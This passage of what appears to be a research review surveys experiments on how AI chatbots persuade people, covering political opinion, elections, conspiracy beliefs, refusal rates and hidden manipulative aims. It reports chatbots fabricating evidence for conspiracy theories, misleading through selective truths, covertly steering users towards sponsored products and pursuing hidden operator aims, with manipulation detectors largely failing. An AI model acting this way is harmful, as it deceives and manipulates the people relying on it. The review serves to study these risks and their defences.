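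An earlier and larger project varied the persuader in many more ways and reached a similar conclusion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. They gave the models eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Telling the models to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the models were told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to moral values did worse than that basic instruction, as did deep canvassing, in which persuaders draw out the other person's experiences and listen without judging.

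Giving the model information about the participant added only 0.43 points on average, although many people have feared that AI would persuade by tailoring its arguments to personal data. Training mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o, released seven months apart and similar in scale, differed by 3.5 points, which is more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. They also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 draft replies would persuade best, and used it to choose each message. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, level with the older GPT-4o. Someone without access to a leading company's best model could therefore build an effective persuasive chatbot.

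The methods that increased persuasion usually reduced accuracy. Software rated 81 per cent of 466,769 claims as accurate, and its scores agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. But when the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, only 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. Those conversations contained about 22 claims, of which 30 per cent, or between six and seven, were inaccurate, compared with about one inaccurate claim in the study's average conversation.

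The falsehoods may not have persuaded people. Telling one model to make up information did not make it more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Across the project, though, conversations with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once the researchers allowed for the total number of claims. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A likely explanation for the loss of accuracy is that a model made to keep producing claims runs short of true ones.

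Participants did not notice much of the inaccuracy. In the later experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones. So during a conversation, checkable claims work much like uncheckable ones. It is less clear how far this finding extends to claims that a chatbot can support with few facts, such as a claim to be conscious.

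### Facts and conspiracy theories

If information changes minds, removing it should weaken a chatbot's effect. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested this on conspiracy theories. They wanted to explain a result from their 2024 paper, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, in which people described a conspiracy theory they believed and then talked to an AI that argued against it. Belief fell by 0.79 standard deviations in one comparison and 1.15 in another (0.8 is conventionally considered a large effect). The size of the effect was surprising because psychologists had often assumed that such beliefs serve needs, such as belonging to a group, that evidence does not affect.

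The new study used the same procedure. Participants named a theory and gave their reasons for believing it, and a model condensed this into a statement. Participants rated how true the statement was, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. In the first of two experiments, with 1,290 American believers, the researchers changed one aspect of the conversation at a time.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
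|---|---|
| Standard version, as in 2024 | 10.9 |
| AI has instructions to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 |
| AI's replies are about half as long | 13.8 |
| Participants believe they are in a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants know that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI argues without facts, evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version was clearly weaker than the standard one. Without facts, the AI used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling instead. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, against about 13 in the other versions. Because this change removed facts, sources and reasoning at once, the experiment cannot show which matters most. The experiment could also reliably detect only large differences, of about 6 or 7 points, so the other changes may each have had a modest effect that it missed.

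Conversations with shorter replies contained a third fewer claims, 17.7 on average instead of 26.2, yet belief fell at least as much. This conflicts less than it seems to with the idea that persuasion depends on the number of claims. In the experiments on British policies, each doubling of the number of claims increased persuasion by about the same amount. Persuasion fell by 4.2 points when the number of claims dropped from 37 to 12, or about 2.6 points for each halving. At that rate, losing a third of the claims would reduce persuasion by about 1.5 points, too little for *Just the Facts* to detect. Costello and colleagues suggest that the right counterevidence may matter more than the amount. The amount could still matter, since someone who believes a theory for a particular reason may need only the fact that answers it, and a longer list is more likely to include that fact.

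Studies disagree on whether conversation itself makes a chatbot more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that conversations were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. In the second experiment in *Just the Facts*, with 903 people, one message written to answer the participant's own reasons achieved an estimated 79 per cent of the effect of a full conversation. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one on controversial American issues. A chatbot can therefore have a large effect without a conversation, though a conversation may add to it.

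In the second experiment, belief fell by 14.6 points among people who had the standard conversation and by 1.4 points in the active control group. Of the people who began by thinking their theory was more likely true than false, 23 per cent thought it was more likely false after the standard conversation, compared with 1.5 per cent in the control group. Most believers therefore kept their belief but held it less strongly. These results concern an AI that argues against conspiracy theories, but chatbots can also persuade people to believe them.

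### Elections

Voters are in some ways a harder test, because during a campaign they have usually already heard a lot about the candidates. Rand and other colleagues ran experiments before the 2024 presidential election in the United States and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. According to Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2025), 2,306 Americans first said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Each then talked to a chatbot that supported one of the two and was instructed to be positive, respectful and factual. The chatbots slightly strengthened the views of people who already favoured the chatbot's candidate and had a larger effect on opponents.

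Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale after talking to the pro-Harris chatbot for about six minutes (Bailey and Torres, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, 2025). In Canada and Poland, voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved by up to about 10 points (The Star, *Studies*, 2025). Rand said that about one in 25 participants in the United States reported changing how they intended to vote, as did about one in 10 in the other two countries (News Central TV, *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*). Such changes could matter in a close election if they lasted until polling day and many voters had these conversations.

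Facts mattered here too. Discussing policy persuaded people more than discussing the candidates' personalities, and Costello and colleagues report that chatbots in the Canadian and Polish experiments lost much of their persuasiveness when they could not use factual claims. Some of the chatbots' claims were inaccurate, even though the models had instructions to be factual. In all three countries, the chatbots that supported candidates on the right made more inaccurate claims, an imbalance that a voter who talked to only one chatbot could not easily notice.

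*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) reports an experiment in which some participants talked to a chatbot running Claude 3.7 Sonnet and others watched a 30- to 60-second campaign advertisement on the same issue. The two had almost exactly the same effect. This is consistent with the finding that AI is more persuasive than debaters in typed conversation, since the comparison here is with a professional video, but it means that AI's advantage depends on what it replaces. A campaign might do better to buy a short advertisement if a chatbot conversation takes several minutes of a voter's attention and is no more persuasive.

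### How long the effects last

When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues surveyed people again a month after a conversation with GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent of the original effect remained. In the American election experiment about a third remained after a month, according to News Central TV. The comparison with human persuaders had the longest follow-up, at 5 to 10 months. Among the 2,782 people who answered again, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about whether to give.

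In the 2024 study of conspiracy beliefs, by contrast, the reduction in belief persisted without substantial change for two months. People who have learned why a particular piece of evidence is wrong may not easily forget it, while new arguments about taxes or immigration come up every week. Neither project tested this explanation, and the difference might instead come from the samples or the length of the follow-up.

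In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found evidence that a chatbot's effects on moral judgements persisted for two weeks. They asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then argued for a more lenient view of acts a participant had rated above the midpoint and a stricter view of those rated below it. Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, average ratings of the acts the chatbot had excused fell from 7.5 to 7.0 after the conversation and were 6.8 at the follow-up. Ratings of the acts it had condemned rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7, though only 26 people contributed to that comparison. The researchers claim that some effects grew over the two weeks, but the follow-up ratings did not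 differ significantly from those taken straight after the conversation.

Even the evidence that the effect persisted calls for some caution, because the chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale. Extreme ratings tend to become less extreme when people answer again (regression to the mean), which would produce the same pattern without any persuasion. The comparison acts, which participants discussed with a neutral chatbot, had average ratings close to the midpoint, so they would show little of this drift. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation. An experiment in which the chatbot sometimes pushed people away from the middle would be a clearer test.

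### Whether it matters that the speaker is an AI

Participants in the comparison with human persuaders did not know whether they were talking to a machine. If people discount what an AI tells them, the effects would be smaller when they know they are talking to one. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested this with written messages about policies, which were labelled as written by an AI, labelled as written by a human or left unlabelled. Nearly 95 per cent of the people who saw a label believed it. The messages moved opinion by 9.74 points on average, and the labels did not significantly affect that shift, how accurate people thought the message was or whether they meant to share it.

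Earlier evidence was more mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as written by an AI rather than a human, especially if the supposed human was an expert. In other work, people disliked vaccine messages more when they thought an AI had written them. Most of these experiments asked people what they thought of a message or its source, whereas the labelling experiment measured whether their opinion of the policy changed. People can mark down a message because of its author and still be persuaded by its content, which would explain much of the disagreement.

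Results from conversations were similar to those of the labelling experiment. In the election experiments, the AI persuaded participants even though they knew it would try to. In *Just the Facts*, telling people in advance that the AI meant to change their minds did not detectably weaken its effect, and the paper cites an experiment in which conspiracy beliefs fell by a similar amount when people thought they were talking to a human expert. Each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale was associated with a fall in belief about 2 points larger, but belief still fell by 10.7 points among people with fairly low trust. A label may tell people what they are dealing with, but there is little reason to expect it to protect them from false claims.

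### From paid participants to ordinary life

Nearly everyone in these experiments had signed up for paid online research and agreed to have a conversation. They also had reasons beyond the money to keep talking. In the study of 19 models, participants could stop after two turns and still collect the full fee, yet the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. In the comparison with human persuaders, AI's advantage appeared in 45 of 49 subgroups, and in people's first session as well as later ones. Volunteers for *Just the Facts* did not know it was about conspiracy theories, and few left when they found out. These checks cannot cover people who would never take part. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that a 14-minute political discussion is hard to reproduce outside a paid survey, and field tests such as the one with undisclosed bots on Reddit are rare. This limitation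 is less serious for people who already choose to spend hours talking to a chatbot.

Text gives AI an advantage that it might lose in speech, because nobody can usefully say 300 words in a second. When AI had to write at human speed, it lost its lead over coached debaters. Human persuaders might also benefit from being seen and heard in person, though existing research offers only weak support for this. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite large experiments in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text, and in which attentive listening during a video call did not add to persuasion. The effect of face-to-face conversation remains an open question. So does the effect of persuasion by a friend or doctor, since all the persuaders in their own experiments were strangers.

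Most of the evidence also consists of self-reported opinions. Only a small part of the effect lasted 5 to 10 months, but politeness or guessing what the researchers hoped to find does not explain that part well. The donation experiment measured behaviour, but the stakes were small, and people who say they intend to vote differently may not do so. None of these measures shows whether a chatbot could persuade someone to do something with serious personal consequences, such as cutting off a relative.

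Finally, participants usually heard only one side. In politics, people hear from both sides, and if both use equally persuasive chatbots, the effects may partly cancel out. Some results suggest that opposing influences do not erase the effect of a conversation. The election experiments took place during real campaigns, and in *Just the Facts*, people who had often heard arguments against their conspiracy theory changed their minds about as much as those who had not. Among people who said that most of their friends and family shared the theory, belief still fell by 7.3 points more than in the control group. But these people met the opposing influences outside the conversation, and none of the comparisons with human persuaders included a rival speaking to the same listener. Someone who talks privately with a chatbot about a hidden danger usually hears no rival either, so the one-sided experiments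 may be more realistic for that situation.

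## Experiments on false and uncheckable claims made by chatbots

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether a chatbot can talk people into a conspiracy theory as well as out of one. They ran four experiments with 3,996 American adults. The procedure resembled that of *Just the Facts*, except that participants named a theory they were unsure about, and the researchers kept only people who rated it between 25 and 75 out of 100. Each person then talked to a chatbot instructed to argue either for or against the theory, with the side chosen at random. In three of the experiments, the instructions also allowed the chatbot to invent evidence.

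People who are unsure can move in either direction, so the experiments compare promoting a theory with debunking it on fairly equal terms. They don't show how far a chatbot could move a firm sceptic. Most of the claims in the experiments were false but checkable. Software that searched the web rated 91 per cent of the theories false and 2 per cent true. In the first three experiments, though, a typical conversation contained about a dozen specific claims and lasted less than six minutes, which left little time to check them.

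### Talking people into a conspiracy theory

The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with its safeguards removed by further training. Belief rose by 13.6 points on average when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against. The second experiment used GPT-4o as OpenAI released it, and belief rose by 11.9 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against. The rise and the fall did not differ in size by a statistically significant amount in either experiment, so arguing for the truth had no clear advantage on average. OpenAI's safeguards made little difference, because the standard model argued for the theory in 97 per cent of conversations, as often as the altered one. The experiments had no control group, but control conversations in *Just the Facts* hardly changed belief, so most of these changes probably came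 from the persuasion.

In one extreme case, a participant began 49 per cent confident that the government was spreading "chemtrails", chemicals supposedly released from aircraft, to control people's behaviour. The standard GPT-4o agreed and supplied fabricated evidence, and the participant ended the conversation 99 per cent confident.

In the first experiment, participants generally rated the chatbot that misled them more favourably than the one that argued against the theory. They gave it 6.2 out of 10 for telling them things they had not heard before, compared with 5.1 for the other, and rated its arguments as slightly stronger and its manner as less adversarial. Trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, slightly more among those the chatbot had tried to mislead. All participants already found their theory partly credible, so the misleading chatbot was agreeing with them while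 the other was contradicting them. They rated the two about equally unbiased, so their impression of a chatbot did not help them tell whether it was misleading them.

When the researchers pooled all four experiments, people who said they trusted AI changed their beliefs more in both directions, while frequent users of AI changed theirs less. Political views, religion and age made no reliable difference. The effect also varied by theory. The gap in belief between people who heard the case for a theory and people who heard the case against it was 38.7 points for the claim that the 9/11 attacks were an inside job, but 18.3 points for the claim of a cover-up at Area 51, an American military base.

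### Where the truth had an advantage

Debunking produced more very large changes in belief than promoting did, although the average changes were similar. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people moved at least 40 points when the chatbot argued against their theory, compared with 7 per cent when it argued in favour. The fourth experiment, which used newer models, had the same pattern. Promoting a theory more often persuaded people that it might have some truth to it, while debunking led a smaller number to abandon it almost completely.

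People also gave up their new beliefs readily when corrected. Everyone who had heard the case for a theory read a notice that the AI might have used false information, then talked to a second chatbot that had the transcript and was told to rebut each false claim. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points during this correction and ended 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. In the second, it fell by 15.4 points and ended 3.2 points below that level. The participant who had become 99 per cent sure about chemtrails finished at 10 per cent.

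This is encouraging, but the conditions were close to ideal. The correction came within minutes, from a chatbot that had access to the specific falsehoods it had to rebut, and after the researchers had admitted that the first chatbot might have lied. People misled by a chatbot at home may get no correction. The method also requires facts that rebut the claim. For an uncheckable claim, a corrector can often say only that there is no good reason to believe it.

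The advantage of debunking over promotion was clearest in what people were willing to say publicly. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the proportion who would share a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would share one opposing it rose by 22.2 points. After promotion, the proportion who would share a supporting post rose by 8.8 points with Claude Opus 4.6, 8.5 with Grok 4 and 4.1 with Gemini 3 Pro, and none of these increases was statistically significant. The researchers suggest that people are more careful about what they publish because sharing falsehoods can damage their reputation. If so, a chatbot that spreads a false belief may harm public debate less than it harms the person who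 holds the belief, though people who keep a belief to themselves also give their friends no chance to correct it.

### Instructions to be accurate, and refusals

In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o that it must always use accurate and truthful arguments. It then raised belief by only 4.6 points when arguing for a theory, but still lowered belief by 11.0 points when arguing against one. The table shows the results from all four experiments when the researchers asked a model to argue for the theory.

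| Model | Conversations in which it did so | Average change in belief (points) | Its supporting claims that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 97% | +13.6 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | 97% | +11.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, with instructions to be accurate | 85% | +4.6 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 | 88.6% |
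| GPT-5.2 | 21% | −14.0 | 3.6% |

The accuracy instruction worked partly by changing which side GPT-4o took. In about 15 per cent of conversations, GPT-4o did not argue for the theory, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the rest, GPT-4o promoted the theory as instructed, and its effect was still 64 per cent of the standard version's.

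The chatbot persuaded participants mostly with true statements. A chatbot can pick out suspicious facts and leave out the context that explains them, or put two true claims side by side so that they seem connected. Researchers call this paltering. In the first three experiments, belief in the theory rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points even in the most accurate quarter of conversations. Checking each claim would not have protected the participants, because the false part was the conclusion. Selective truth also misled the simulated users in Chandra and colleagues' study.

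Participants in the third experiment were recruited separately and were about 11 years younger on average than those in the first two, so the comparison with the standard GPT-4o is less secure than one within a single experiment. However, age had no reliable link with how much people's views changed, and the large difference between promoting and debunking appeared within the third experiment.

In the fourth experiment, each participant talked to one of four leading models, assigned at random. When instructed to promote the theory, GPT-5.2 argued against it in 62.5 per cent of conversations and refused outright in another 15.6 per cent. The other three models nearly always complied. The share of claims that were false was more than twice as high for Gemini 3 Pro as for Claude Opus 4.6, but Gemini changed participants' beliefs less. This fits the earlier evidence that people respond to apparent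 facts whether or not they are true, although other differences between the models could also explain the result.

Refusal rates also varied widely in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026), a study of how often models tried to persuade someone of various claims when instructed to. Leading models tested in August 2025 almost never refused to argue for conspiracy theories. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, released later, refused 15 to 20 per cent of requests about conspiracies and about undermining human control. They almost always refused to promote plainly harmful conduct such as terrorism, whereas Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request.

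These results do not show steady progress. Claude Opus 4.5 refused up to a fifth of the requests about conspiracies and human control, but its successor, Opus 4.6, complied in 97 per cent of conversations in the experiment on belief. The two tests used different instructions and topics, so the newer model is not necessarily worse. Results can also vary with a model's settings. Kowal and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro tried to persuade people of plainly harmful things about 90 per cent of the time at a low level of reasoning and about 25 per cent at a high one.

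To refuse to mislead, a model also needs some sign that the claim is false. Most popular conspiracy theories have published rebuttals that a model can use. If a user suspects that her employer is reading her messages, there is no rebuttal to find, and the model could not use a rule against false statements to decide what to say. It could still decline to assert claims it has no evidence for, but that is a different safeguard from the one in these experiments.

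### Wrong answers when money is at stake

In the conspiracy experiments, participants lost nothing if they ended up believing something false. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, gave people a financial reason to resist. Their first experiment had 1,242 participants, of whom 888 took a ten-question quiz with two possible answers per question and earned money for correct ones. Some worked alone. The others exchanged messages about each question with either a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model from 2024. Software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the correct answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others, and human persuaders earned money when they succeeded. The quiz takers knew their partner might be a person or an AI and that its advice might not help.

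People working alone got 70.2 per cent of the questions right. Their score rose to 82.4 per cent when Claude argued for the correct answer and fell to 55.1 per cent when it argued for the wrong one. When humans did the persuading, the scores were 78.0 and 62.4 per cent, a smaller effect in both directions. People still rejected Claude's wrong answers slightly more often than they accepted them.

Anyone could have looked up the answers to most of the questions, but the rules prohibited web searches, so people could not check the advice during the quiz. Some questions asked for forecasts, which nobody could have checked at the time. Leaving these out raised the rate at which people followed Claude's correct advice from 88.6 to 94.0 per cent, and lowered the rate for its wrong advice from 45.7 to 40.0 per cent. People were therefore worse at telling good advice from bad when the question was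 about the future. This may only mean that forecasts are harder, since people who would have chosen the wrong answer anyway count as following wrong advice. But that difficulty is also a disadvantage of uncheckable claims, because a listener who knows little about the answer has little basis for doubting a confident adviser.

People could also find out during the quiz that their adviser was unreliable. On the first question, they followed Claude about 13 percentage points more often than they followed human persuaders. This lead shrank by about one point with each further question, almost entirely because people accepted Claude's wrong answers less often. The rate at which people followed Claude's advice fell from 72.6 per cent to 60.5 per cent after it had argued for a wrong answer and they had remained at least 80 per cent confident of the right one, a drop that did not occur with human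 persuaders.

This exploratory analysis suggests that people can learn to distrust a chatbot if they already know some of the answers. Someone who asks only about things they cannot check would have no such chance to notice its errors. Testing a chatbot on a few familiar subjects first might help, though correct answers to trivia would be weak evidence that its claims about what an employer is hiding are true.

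The lead over humans was less clear with a second model, DeepSeek v3. People followed its advice 62.6 per cent of the time, not significantly more than the 59.3 per cent for human persuaders. It was better than humans at promoting wrong answers, at 34.7 per cent compared with 28.2 per cent. The human figures came from the first experiment, so participants were not randomly assigned between human and DeepSeek persuaders. In a randomised comparison with people working alone, DeepSeek's wrong advice cut scores from 75.3 to 57.8 per cent.

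Liu and colleagues looked for features of the messages that might explain Claude's success. Claude wrote about five times as much as the human persuaders, but when the researchers considered several features together, only words expressing complete certainty, such as "completely" and "totally", clearly helped to account for its advantage. They did not vary these words experimentally, so something else in the messages that used them may have persuaded people. If expressing certainty does persuade people, a chatbot could make an uncheckable claim more convincing without having any evidence for it.

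### Events about which little is known

Some claims cannot be checked yet because the events they concern have only just happened. After a gunman shot at Donald Trump in July 2024, the public knew almost nothing about his motives. Within a week, half of Americans in a representative survey had heard the claim that the attack was staged, and 11 per cent believed it. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) report one experiment run 3 to 11 days after that attack and another run 6 to 8 days after the assassination of Charlie Kirk, an American political activist, in September 2025.

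The two experiments, one on the Trump attack and one on the Kirk assassination, included 1,514 people who held a conspiratorial view of the event. Half of them talked to a version of Google's Gemini that tried to change their minds, a quarter read a list of 15 facts about the attack, and the rest discussed with the AI whether cats or dogs make better companions. Participants' belief in their own theory fell more in the first group than in the cats-or-dogs group, by 7.0 points in the Trump experiment and 7.5 points in the Kirk experiment. It also fell more than among those who read the facts, by 5.6 and 6.5 points. These effects are about half the size of those in *Just the Facts*, though the models and participants differed.

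One question was whether there were "hidden or undisclosed factors" behind the attack. This is nearly impossible to check, because a lack of evidence could mean that the factors are still hidden. Belief in such factors nevertheless fell by about 7.6 points in both experiments.

The AI adapted its arguments to the information available. After the attack on Trump, it relied less on evidence and reasoning than in conversations about older theories. It more often urged caution while so much was unknown, recommended credible sources and asked what kind of evidence would change the person's mind. By the time of the Kirk experiment, the public knew more about the gunman, including messages he had sent to his partner and others he had engraved on bullets, and the AI's arguments were much more like those it used for older theories.

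This seems to conflict with *Just the Facts*, in which a chatbot that could not use facts, evidence or reasoning lost most of its effect. But the AI used after the Trump attack could still reason, for example by pointing out that an unanswered question is not evidence of a plot. Costello, Rabb and colleagues also suggest that belief in new theories is easier to weaken because believers have little evidence either and have not yet become attached to the theories. They did not assign the arguments at random, so the experiments cannot show which ones worked.

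Doubting a plot did not always mean accepting the official account. Trust in that account rose by 5.1 points in the Kirk experiment but did not clearly change after the Trump attack, when officials had little account to offer. "I don't know" may be the most reasonable position when information is so scarce.

The AI also made mistakes about recent events. In 34 conversations after Kirk's death, it claimed that he had not been murdered, presumably because its training data ended before the attack. Participants could easily have caught that error, but might have found it much harder to spot a mistake about the gunman's motives.

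In both experiments the AI had instructions to argue against a conspiracy, whatever the facts turned out to be. If there had been a real plot, the same conversation might have lowered belief in something true. The results show that people can become less sure of an uncheckable claim after a short conversation, but not that a chatbot could persuade them to believe one. The experiments with GPT-4o and newer models make such persuasion plausible, but those chatbots promoted established theories, which people have written a great deal to support.

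The researchers also tested whether the scepticism lasted. Two months after the first attack on Trump, police found a second gunman on his property. Among people who returned for another survey, those who had talked to the debunking AI had about half the odds of saying that the truth about the new incident would stay hidden from most people. After the Kirk experiment, however, the same treatment had no detectable effect on beliefs about a later shooting at a church in Michigan. People who had talked to the AI scored 3.3 points lower on general conspiracy beliefs, but the difference was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for which participants had returned.

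### Whether people check what they could check

Many false claims from chatbots are easy to check, so one way to protect people is to encourage them to check. In *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, McVerry (2026) reports an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar with 477 people who thought they were testing a new health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a prepared list and received false information, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People found the chatbot more credible when it wrote more conversationally, even when the claim was ridiculous.

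One group of participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. A second group had to click a button that checked the answer before they could continue, a third could choose whether to click it, and a fourth had neither the icon nor the button. Nearly half of those with a choice checked the answer. Trust in the chatbot fell only among people who clicked the button, not among those who just saw the icon.

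People who choose to check an answer may already have been suspicious of it, which could explain some of their lower trust. The compulsory button helps to rule this out, because even trusting people had to click it. In everyday life, the share of people who check could be higher or lower than half. Checking took one click in the experiment, while people elsewhere usually have to search for the information themselves. But someone who really has cancer has a much better reason to check than a volunteer testing a website.

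A verification button also works only when there is evidence to check the claim against. It can find medical studies of ginger, but it can't find out what a user's colleagues privately think of her. It might confirm that the colleagues exist and work where the chatbot says they do, but that wouldn't help show whether the claim is true. Marking those details as correct could make an unsupported story look better supported than it is.

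Discussing a news item with an AI can help people judge that item without making them better at judging others on their own. In *Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) had 80 people judge whether news headlines and their accompanying images were real. Discussing an item with an AI raised accuracy from about 60 per cent to 90 per cent, but when the same people judged new items alone, their accuracy was back at 60 per cent.

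*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), a later project by the same group, found that people's performance improved by 21 per cent while they had the AI's help, but their ability to detect false news without it declined by 15.3 per cent over time. The two projects differ on whether unaided judgement stays the same or gets worse, but neither found that it improved. If people don't learn from such conversations how to judge news items, which at least have right answers, they are unlikely to learn how to judge claims that nobody can verify.

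### Hidden motives

A chatbot's advice can be accurate and still serve someone else's interests. Users can look up a product it recommends, but they cannot read the operator's instructions to it. Even if they can check every statement, they cannot check the motive behind the advice, so they cannot tell how far to discount it.

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) studied chatbots with hidden motives in an experiment with 1,035 people in the United States and Britain. Participants chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing or whether they could trust companies with their data, and discussed it with GPT-4o for 5 to 10 turns. Some versions of the chatbot had a hidden aim that would benefit the operator and harm the user, such as encouraging spending, collecting personal data or making the user more dependent on the chatbot. Others had a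 hidden aim that was good for the user, or no hidden aim. Before and after the conversation, participants rated a statement related to the aim. For investing, the statement was that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments.

The researchers then applied four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging how persuasive a text is. The scores did not correlate with how much people's beliefs had changed. Leading models did better when asked to predict the change directly, but their predictions correlated only moderately with the actual change, at about 0.3 to 0.5. Software that looks for flattery or emotional pressure may therefore miss the conversations that influence people most. Shen and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which chatbots with hidden aims moved people towards harmful financial and emotional choices. Giving the chatbots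 explicit psychological strategies added little to the effect of the hidden aims.

People resist a chatbot's manipulation much better when they learn what it is trying to do. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested an interface that labels manipulative tactics during a conversation, highlights the words that carry them and explains what hidden aim they could serve. All 488 participants asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, but only some had the interface. The beliefs of participants with the interface moved 78 per cent less towards the chatbot's aim than the beliefs of those without it. Participants with the interface also considered the chatbot's advice more biased and the chatbot less ethical and reliable.

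This effect is much larger than those of AI labels and advance warnings, which made no detectable difference in earlier experiments. One likely reason is that the labels and warnings gave people no reason to think the arguments were bad, whereas learning that an adviser is meant to get you to spend more money is a reason to doubt its advice about spending. The interface also repeated its message throughout the conversation and pointed to particular words, which may have contributed to its success.

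Smith and colleagues had first interviewed 12 people who tried an early version. Its chatbot was so pushy that people often noticed the manipulation, and the researchers made it subtler for the main experiment. Some interviewees had sensed the pressure but could not identify it. One described "the feeling that it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how". The interviewees used short labels beneath the messages but mostly ignored a detailed side panel, which they found overwhelming.

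Every participant in the main experiment talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the result does not show whether the interface helps people distinguish good advice from bad. The interface may have made them distrust all advice, which would be harmful if the software raised false alarms about honest chatbots. An operator who wants to hide a chatbot's aim would have no reason to install such an interface. An independent tool would have to infer the hidden aim from the conversation, and the work on detecting manipulation suggests this will be difficult.

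*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports two experiments on hidden advertising by chatbots. In them, 2,012 people shopped in a realistic online store, under conditions that ranged from ordinary search placement to a chatbot that covertly promoted sponsored products. The chatbots, which used five leading models, were highly effective at steering people towards sponsored products, and most shoppers did not notice.

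Labels did not solve the problem. The researchers think this may be because people saw the word "Sponsored" beside a product without connecting it to what the chatbot said about it. Participants found the labels less informative than the full explanation at the end, which described the experiment as a study of AI-driven manipulation. This fits the result from the interface that explained tactics. A small label marks a product as an advertisement, but shoppers also need to know that the chatbot's friendly comparison of two coffee machines is part of the advertising.

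### What a chatbot says about itself

There is much less evidence about claims that a chatbot is conscious or in pain. The 2025 review *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* describes an experiment in which participants could earn more money in an economic game by "harming" an AI. The AI described its suffering at length and pleaded with them to stop if they harmed it, and expressed gratitude or relief in equal detail if they spared it. These messages had only a limited effect on whether participants thought the AI was sentient, and participants tended to regard them as pretence.

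Pleading may therefore be less persuasive than a list of apparent facts. But the participants' choices determined which message they received, and people willing to harm the AI may already have been more doubtful that it could suffer. A stronger test would randomly assign people to a chatbot that claims to be conscious, denies it or doesn't mention it, and keep the rest of the conversation the same.

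The same method could test more ordinary claims, such as a chatbot saying it has contacted the police or has access to private files. Researchers could also measure whether people act on such a claim, for example by waiting for help instead of calling for it themselves.

The setting may matter as much as the claim. Participants in the game met the AI briefly and had a financial reason not to believe that it was suffering. The review suggests that companion apps such as Replika may be a better place to study belief in an AI's feelings, because users can form emotional bonds with their AI companions.

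## Experiments on how people judge reports of danger

Psychologists know much more about how people respond to reports of danger than about how they respond to a chatbot that claims to suffer, though most of the experiments on danger used statements from human sources. Several test whether people show negatively biased credulity, a tendency to believe claims about hazards more readily than claims about benefits.

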